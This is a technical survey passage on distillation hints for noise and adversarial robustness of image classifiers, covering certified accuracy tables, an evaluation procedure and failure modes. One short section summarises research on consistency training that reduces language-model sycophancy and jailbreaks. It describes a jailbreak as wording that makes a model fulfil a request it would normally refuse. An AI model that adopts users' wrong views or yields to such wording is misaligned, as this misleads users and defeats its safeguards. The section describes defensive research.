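The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the best noise level for each radius. If the classifier's internals are hidden, the denoiser trains on substitute classifiers instead.

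| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Denoiser trained on substitutes | 45% | 20% | 13% |
| Denoiser trained through the classifier | 56% | 41% | 19% |
| Classifier trained with noise augmentation | 59% | 45% | 21% |

A denoiser trained through the classifier nearly matches noise augmentation on CIFAR-10. The gap is much wider on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 4% without a denoiser, 33% with one and 52% with noise augmentation.

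Salman and colleagues got about the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and four commercial image services whether they used the classifier's predictions as the hint or trained with the true labels instead. This is expected, because a well-trained classifier's predictions for its training images mostly match the labels. The hint's practical advantage is that it also works on unlabelled images.

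Denoisers trained only to reproduce the clean image produced better-looking pictures but generally lower certified accuracy than those trained for classification. They were much quicker to train, however. The smallest CIFAR-10 denoiser took 0.8 hours to learn reconstruction and 9.8 hours to learn the stability objective from scratch. Jeong and Shin needed only 4.6 hours to train an entire classifier with noise augmentation, although on a different graphics processor. On ImageNet, reconstruction training took 8.8 hours and fine-tuning took up to 42 hours, both on four processors. Denoised smoothing is therefore more useful for avoiding changes to the classifier than for saving computation.

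Later work uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, as ready-made denoisers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) warns that denoising in several steps is slow and lets errors accumulate, so the result can differ substantially from the clean image. The frozen classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on. A hint based on the classifier's answer might reduce this mismatch, since it penalises differences that change the classification.

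### Certified stability from a teacher

Methods such as SmoothAdv achieve large certified radii but take a long time to train. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) uses such a method once, to train a teacher, and then trains students on the teacher's outputs. The loss is a shared-noise hint without labels, $\|t(x+\delta)-s(x+\delta)\|$, so the teacher must already be stable under noise.

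Their theoretical argument needs a small repair. Let $t_y$ and $s_y$ be the probabilities that the two networks give the correct class on noisy copies. The published bound leaves out the teacher's own probability, so for a perfect match it says only that the average $s_y$ is at least zero. Keeping that term gives a useful result:

$$\mathbb{E}\,s_y\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,t_y-\mathbb{E}\,|t_y-s_y|$$

A student that stays close to a good teacher on noisy images must therefore give the correct class a high average probability. Certification counts how often the student predicts each class instead of averaging its probabilities, so even this bound is only a guide to certified stability.

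The teacher was a 110-layer network trained with SmoothMix, another method that uses adversarial perturbations. It took 19 hours to train and had a certified accuracy of 57.4% at radius 0.5. The table lists both figures for three students on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, with training times in hours.

| Student | Noise augmentation | SmoothMix, no teacher | Hint from SmoothMix teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
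| ResNeXt | 48.7% (4.6 h) | 53.8% (45.2 h) | 58.3% (4.8 h) |
| DLA | 54.5% (3.1 h) | 57.7% (35.6 h) | 58.3% (3.5 h) |
| RegNetX | 50.3% (3.1 h) | 56.4% (15.4 h) | 59.4% (3.4 h) |

Compared with noise augmentation, the hint raises certified accuracy by 4 to 10 points at radius 0.5 and lowers it by 2 to 4 points at radius 0, with about the same training time. That time excludes training the teacher, so the method is slow if the teacher is used for only one student. With a smaller teacher, training both networks took 10.1 hours, compared with 19.0 for SmoothMix alone, and the student's average radius was only slightly lower (0.540 against 0.550).

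The hint's lead over SmoothMix is less certain, partly because the students trained for 200 epochs and the SmoothMix networks for 150. When Vaishnavi and colleagues gave SmoothMix the students' training settings, the hint's lead shrank to 3.3 points for ResNeXt and 2.1 for RegNetX, and DLA did 0.3 points better without the hint. Each figure comes from one run.

Vaishnavi and colleagues trained another teacher with Jeong and Shin's consistency loss, which takes little compute, and its students reached 58.9% to 59.6%. The same three architectures trained directly with that loss reached 55.5% to 57.4%. The hint thus seems to add 2 to 3 points to a good method without a teacher, although the two sets of networks again had different training schedules.

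On ImageNet, weaker teachers held their students back. ResNet-50 students of three ResNet-18 teachers had average radii between 0.576 and 0.684 at $\sigma=0.5$, almost the same as their teachers. Training ResNet-50 directly with the teachers' methods gave 0.653 to 0.820. With the same architecture and noise level, Jeong and Shin got 0.733 from noise augmentation alone, which is higher than any of the students' radii. Adding a label loss might let a student outperform its teacher, but the experiments didn't include one.

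### Consistency training of language models

A similar method trains language models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. The model's behaviour on a plain prompt is the training target for an altered version of that prompt, such as one that adds the user's opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies this method to sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's view even if it is wrong, and to jailbreaks, where special wording gets a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse.

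One version matches the model's responses, like an output hint, and the other matches its internal activations, like a hidden-layer hint. The response version protected better against jailbreaks, but the activation version had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers had expected more from training on activations. Both versions take their targets from the model itself, so nobody has to write the desired responses, and the targets don't become outdated as the model changes.

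Success on altered prompts is not evidence of stability under random noise, and the certified radius doesn't apply to these prompts. Someone usually chooses the words of a jailbreak for their effect, so it is closer to an adversarial perturbation than to random noise, and no $\sigma$ describes the distance between two prompts. Some alterations also change the correct answer, whereas an image of a cat with moderate Gaussian noise still shows a cat.

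## Testing whether the hint helped

A hint has helped if the student classifies more noisy images correctly than a student trained equally well with noise but no teacher, without losing accuracy on clean images. The difference is often less than one percentage point, so uneven tuning or training length can decide the result. Accuracy under random noise is also poor evidence that a network resists deliberate attacks. When training includes attacks, a robust teacher has raised accuracy under attack by up to about 5 points in the better experiments. However, some very robust teachers have produced students that did worse than a good student trained without a teacher.

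### The procedure

1. Choose one student architecture, one training set and one number of weight updates. Use them for ordinary training, noise augmentation, plain distillation, and noise with a hint.
2. Give every run the same number of tuning trials, and choose its settings and stopping epoch by accuracy on noisy validation images. The runs with a hint have to fit their hint weight and temperature into that number.
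3. Retrain each run at its chosen settings with at least five new random seeds.
4. Make one fixed set of noisy test images and use it for every student. Include the training noise level, levels above and below it, and types of noise absent from training.
5. Record clean accuracy, noisy accuracy and flip rate for every seed.
6. Repeat this for several training noise levels, and compare the students' noisy accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

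Equal tuning matters because the best of several trials is partly lucky. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best of ten equally good settings will score on average about 0.4 points above the typical one. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.05$, Soft Randomization beats noise augmentation in clean accuracy by about the same amount, 0.43 points. Retraining with new seeds removes this luck. With the five seeds per method that Arani and colleagues used, the standard error of the 0.43-point difference is about 0.15 points. With one seed each, it would be about 0.34 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

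Testing both students on the same noisy images also reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their accuracies. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, the student with the hint is right on 330 that the other student gets wrong, and wrong on 270 that the other gets right. The student with the hint then leads by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.24. If each student were tested on a separate set of 10,000 images and had an accuracy near 85%, the standard error would be about 0.5. Neither standard error includes the variation between seeds.

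The noise a network meets in use rarely matches the training noise exactly. Zhou and colleagues tested this for weight noise by letting the noise level vary by 20% over time and by another 20% between weights. At an average $\eta$ of 0.1, their CIFAR-10 network was 92.86% accurate with the hint and 91.81% accurate with noise training alone. The gain was about the same when the noise varied less. These tests still used Gaussian noise of roughly the expected strength, and a different kind of disturbance is a harder test. For example, Soft Randomization lowered accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images.

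Students need to be compared at equal clean accuracy because training with more noise usually makes them more stable but less accurate on clean images. Interpolation between the published CIFAR-10 results shows that Soft Randomization at $\sigma=0.05$ has the same clean accuracy as noise augmentation at about $\sigma=0.042$, and Soft Randomization at $\sigma=0.1$ matches noise augmentation at about $\sigma=0.087$. The hint therefore allows 15% to 20% more training noise at the same clean accuracy. A fair test would compare these pairs under noise, instead of two students trained with the same $\sigma$.

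### Fewer flips but more mistakes

The flip rate can improve while noisy accuracy gets worse. The table gives an invented example with 100 test images, each classified once without noise and once with it.

| Clean prediction and noisy prediction | Noise augmentation | Noise with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 85 | 82 |
| Right, then wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong, then right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, then a different wrong class | 1 | 1 |
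| The same wrong class both times | 2 | 12 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 95% | 86% |
| **Noisy accuracy** | 87% | 83% |
| **Flip rate** | 13% | 6% |

The hint more than halves the flip rate, but the student classifies four fewer noisy images correctly. It has become more consistent partly by giving the same wrong answer with and without noise on 12 images. Reporting all five counts shows this and takes no extra work once both predictions are available.

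Something similar happens with Soft Randomization when the training noise is very strong. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.5 slightly increases the share of the student's correct clean predictions that stay correct under Gaussian noise. But the share of all images it classifies correctly both with and without the noise falls from 87% at $\sigma=0.1$ to about 68% at $\sigma=0.5$.

### Random noise and chosen perturbations

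Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by some margin in score, and this lead changes roughly linearly with the pixel values. Let $g_j$ be its derivative with respect to pixel value $j$. Gaussian noise changes the lead by a random amount, whereas an attack that may move each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ can choose the worst direction for every one:

$$\text{noise: standard deviation }\ \sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_j^2}\qquad\qquad\text{attack: reduction of }\ \varepsilon\textstyle\sum_j|g_j|$$

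With random noise, most of the individual effects cancel. With an attack, they all add up.

For a CIFAR-10 image, suppose all 3,072 derivatives have the same size $a$. Noise at $\sigma=0.05$ then changes the lead by a typical $2.8a$, while an attack with $\varepsilon=0.031$ can reduce it by $95a$. A lead of $10a$ survives all but about one in 6,500 draws of the noise. Yet an attack can overturn it by moving each pixel value by 0.0033, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. (The gap is smaller if only a few pixels matter.)

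Training on noise reduces the derivatives, which helps against both random noise and attacks, but in this example they would have to shrink almost tenfold for the lead to survive the full attack. The certified radius does turn stability under noise into a guarantee against attacks, but the guarantee covers only short perturbations and applies only to a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

### Soft Randomization under attack

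Arani and colleagues attacked their student networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point near the image and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. It then moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any that have moved beyond the limit $\varepsilon$, and repeats. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, using the worst result from five random starts.

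| Training | Clean | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation, σ = 0.05 | 92.14% | 0.38% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Soft Randomization, σ = 0.05 | 92.57% | 15.56% | 3.80% | 1.91% |
| Noise augmentation, σ = 0.2 | 83.41% | 12.19% | 9.83% | 9.68% |
| Soft Randomization, σ = 0.2 | 84.07% | 24.14% | 16.87% | 15.98% |
| Noise augmentation, σ = 0.5 | 68.39% | 22.34% | 20.87% | 20.79% |
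| Soft Randomization, σ = 0.5 | 68.95% | 23.54% | 21.85% | 21.79% |

At $\sigma=0.05$, nearly all of the hint's apparent 15-point gain in accuracy under attack disappears when the attack takes more steps, because the 20-step attack had not found most of the errors. Arani and colleagues write that Soft Randomization maintains its robustness after 100 steps. This is roughly true at $\sigma=0.2$, but at $\sigma=0.05$ accuracy halves between 100 and 1,000 steps.

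They also argue that gradient-based attacks work properly on their students, because accuracy falls to zero as the limit $\varepsilon$ increases. Their own results show that this check is too weak. The $\sigma=0.05$ student classifies 7.37% of images correctly under the 20-step attack with a limit of 20/255, but only 1.91% under a 1,000-step attack with a limit of 8/255. Every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so the student's worst-case accuracy at 20/255 can't exceed 1.91%.

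More of the benefit remains at $\sigma=0.2$, where the student with the hint is still 6.3 points ahead after 1,000 steps and has slightly higher clean accuracy. On SVHN, its lead is 17 points (34.48% against 17.40%). These results suggest that the hint makes the network harder to attack, although confirming this would require an attack that doesn't rely on gradients. At $\sigma=0.5$, the lead on CIFAR-10 is only one point.

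### High temperature and defensive distillation

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a high temperature may explain why a hint helps a network with noisy weights. The derivative of the student's softened probability for class $i$ with respect to a weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial s_i^{\tau}}{\partial w}=\frac1\tau\,s_i^{\tau}\sum_j s_j^{\tau}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w}-\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial w}\right)$$

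The factor $1/\tau$ makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the weights, which might stabilise training. Zhou and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation and leave a formal analysis to later work.

The formula is correct, but smaller derivatives of the probabilities don't make predictions more stable. Suppose cat has a score of 4 and dog a score of 2, and noise raises the dog's score to 5. At temperature 1, the probability of cat falls from 88% to 27%. At temperature 6, it falls only from 58% to 46%. The prediction changes from cat to dog at both temperatures, because dividing all the scores by the temperature doesn't change which is largest.

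The argument is also doubtful as an explanation of training, because the factor $\tau^2$ in the loss offsets the weaker gradients at high temperatures. Noise in a score therefore disturbs the hint's gradient about equally at temperatures 10 and 20. If the factor $1/\tau$ were the main benefit, the highest temperatures should work best, but Zhou and colleagues got better results with temperatures between 2 and 10. They did measure a gain in predictions from the hint under weight noise, but it probably has another cause.

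Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, shows why the distinction matters. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network on labels and then distilled it at a raised temperature into a second network of the same architecture. The second network resisted the attack they tested, but later attacks defeated the defence. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to the attack but the errors remain.

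Temperature can cause gradient masking by itself. A network needs a score difference of 40 to give one of two classes a probability of 88% at temperature 20. If it then runs at temperature 1, it gives the other class a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic may round the gradient of the loss to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by 20 before computing the gradient restores the direction without changing any prediction.

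Goldblum and colleagues checked that a high distillation temperature alone offers no protection. They distilled an ordinary teacher at temperature 30 into two students, which had clean accuracies of 94.92% and 93.53% on CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step attack, the accuracy of both students and the teacher fell to 0.0%.

### Hints during adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random noise in noise augmentation with perturbations computed by attacking the network as it trains. Goldblum and colleagues make the same change to the clean-to-noisy hint. At each step they attack the student, then train it so that its output on the attacked image matches the teacher's output on the clean one. In most of their experiments the loss has no label term, so they use the labels only to direct the attack.

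Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, give the attacked image to the teacher as well as the student, and mix the teacher's probabilities with the true label. Their teacher and student have the same architecture, so any gain doesn't depend on a larger teacher. The table compares students of robust teachers with adversarially trained networks without a teacher. All attacks are limited to 8/255. Goldblum and colleagues used a 20-step attack, and Maroto and colleagues used AutoAttack, which is stronger and combines several attacks.

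| Student and dataset | Clean, no teacher | Clean, with teacher | Attacked, no teacher | Attacked, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum: MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 80.50% | 82.63% | 46.90% | 50.42% |
| Goldblum: MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 55.62% | 55.47% | 22.80% | 27.64% |
| Maroto: ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.22% | 82.70% | 46.99% | 47.66% |
| Maroto: WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 87.78% | 88.40% | 58.18% | 61.23% |
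| Maroto: ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.91% | 56.87% | 19.67% | 24.61% |
| Maroto: WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 61.98% | 62.18% | 29.58% | 30.67% |

The hint helps most clearly with the two smaller students on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under attack rises by nearly 5 points and clean accuracy barely changes. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the hint raises accuracy under attack by 0.7 points but lowers clean accuracy by 1.5, so it may only have traded clean accuracy for robustness. The comparisons by Maroto and colleagues also favour the hint somewhat. For the ResNet-18 students, they tuned the teacher's stopping point and the share of true labels for the best result, and they used different learning-rate schedules for teachers and students. Training the network on the student's schedule but without a teacher would show how much of the gain comes from the hint.

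The robustness in these experiments doesn't appear to result from too weak an attack. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of Goldblum and colleagues' CIFAR-10 student only from 50.42% to 49.98%, whereas Soft Randomization at $\sigma=0.05$ lost most of its accuracy under the same change.

Nearly all the protection comes from the attacks during training, and an ordinary teacher added practically nothing. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as the teacher, the method gave MobileNetV2 an accuracy of 44.61% under attack and 84.18% on clean images. TRADES, a rival method that uses no teacher and penalises differences between the network's own outputs on clean and attacked images, gave 44.79% and 83.59%.

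A robust teacher did not reliably make the student robust when training included no attacks. After distillation on clean images, MobileNetV2 classified 38.21% of attacked images correctly with a robust ResNet-18 as its teacher, but only 5.46% with a robust WideResNet, even though the WideResNet was itself slightly more accurate under attack. With the ResNet-18 teacher, giving the labels just 5% of the weight reduced the student's accuracy on attacked images from 38.21% to 9.65%. As in the two-pixel example, many students can agree with the teacher on clean images and behave differently on images close to them.

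Adversarial training and the new method both took about 41 hours. The hint added no training time because computing the attacks takes up most of those hours. With a faster attack scheme, training took about 5 hours, and the hint made a larger difference. Accuracy under attack was 37.07% with the hint and 23.13% without it, at similar clean accuracy.

### Why stronger teachers can fail

More robust teachers don't necessarily produce more robust students. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) distilled four robust teachers into ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using RSLAD, an existing method. The last column shows how much the student's accuracy under a 20-step attack fell between its best epoch and its final one.

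| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's late fall |
|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |
| 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |

The weakest of the four teachers produced the best student. Two of the four produced students that did worse than TRADES without a teacher, which reached 46.46%. Lee and Chung then tried six earlier distillation methods with two teachers chosen because they transfer badly, and every ResNet-18 student scored below TRADES, at 40.57% to 44.94%. With a teacher that transfers well, the same six methods reached 48.67% to 52.55%.

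The choice of baseline also matters. With the strongest teacher, all six methods beat ordinary adversarial training (40.85%) but lose to TRADES. That 40.85% is well below the 46.99% that Maroto and colleagues report for adversarial training with the same architecture, dataset and attack limit. Late overfitting probably explains much of this gap, which is larger than the gain from most hints.

Lee and Chung attribute the bad results to teachers that remain very confident on images that fool the student. When they made a good teacher's output more confident by mixing in more of the true label, the student overfitted more and its results varied more between training sets. This is better evidence than a correlation between teachers, because only the targets changed. To remedy the problem, they weight each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version, so that images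 on which the teacher is certain have little influence. With the two teachers that transferred badly, this raises the student to about 50.3%, nearly 4 points above TRADES.

The result also depends on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all six earlier methods beat TRADES even with a teacher that transferred badly (17.73% to 22.52%, against 13.33% for TRADES), and their clean accuracy was more than 11 points higher.

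In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) attribute the failures to training images that a student can't learn to classify robustly. In all 60 training runs, ResNet-18 misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, even at its best epoch. For a much larger network, the number was 1,559. If the teacher is confident about such an image because of a feature the student can't represent, the student can match that confidence only by memorising irrelevant details. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a two-layer network that can't use the relevant feature. If the teacher is uncertain, the network doesn't memorise such details within the training time they analyse.

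The experiment tested five distillation methods with one confident and one uncertain teacher. The teachers' average entropy on the hard images was 0.06 and 1.88 respectively, where 0 means certainty and 2.30 means that all ten classes are equally likely. Under a 20-step attack, the confident teacher's students averaged 42.46% accuracy and the uncertain teacher's students averaged 54.97%. However, the confident teacher's students had fallen 7.23 points from their peak, while the uncertain teacher's students had fallen 0.53. The two groups were only about 6 points apart at their peaks, so early stopping would have removed roughly half the gap. The two teachers also differ in other ways, but entropy on hard images predicted student accuracy across a wider collection of teachers too.

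Maroto and colleagues stopped the teacher early instead, which made their ResNet-18 students more robust but less accurate on clean images. Stopping early didn't help a larger network trained with generated images and stronger data augmentation, perhaps because that network began memorising much later. Researchers are still studying how to choose and weight teachers, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of hint to certified robustness.

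Overconfidence could cause similar trouble with random noise, because a clean-to-noisy hint stays confident even when the noise has hidden the object. The effect is probably weaker, since fresh noise in every epoch makes memorising harder. Better resistance to attacks also doesn't guarantee better accuracy on corrupted images. Under AutoAttack, one of the students that Lee and Chung trained with their weighting classified 50.35% of images correctly, compared with 40.57% for an RSLAD student of the same teacher. On unattacked images with natural shifts and corruptions such as noise and blur, Lee and Chung's student scored 74.47% and the RSLAD student 74.97%.

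### Common failures

To check whether a student has learned its teacher's errors, one should count how many of the teacher's mistakes it repeats and compare that with the count for a student trained with noise but no hints. Some overlap is normal because most networks misclassify difficult images. The other signs come from the validation results and the tests in the procedure.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
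|---|---|---|
| Inherited teacher errors | The student repeats clearly more of the teacher's mistakes than a student without a hint does, including the same wrong classes | Give the labels more weight, ignore the hint where the teacher contradicts a reliable label, or use a teacher with better probabilities |
| Too strong a hint | The mismatch with the teacher keeps shrinking as the hint weight rises, but noisy validation accuracy falls; with a self-hint, most images may get the same answer | Lower the hint weight and keep the label loss |
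| Noise mismatch | Accuracy is good at the training noise level but poor at other levels, on clean images or under another disturbance such as fog | Measure the noise in actual use, train on a range of levels and include some clean images |
| Training too long | Noisy validation accuracy peaks and then falls while training accuracy keeps rising | Stop every run at its own validation peak; if the fall is steep, try a less confident teacher |
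| Masked gradients | Accuracy under attack keeps falling as the number of steps grows | Use more steps, compute gradients from the scores instead of the probabilities, and add an attack that needs no gradients |
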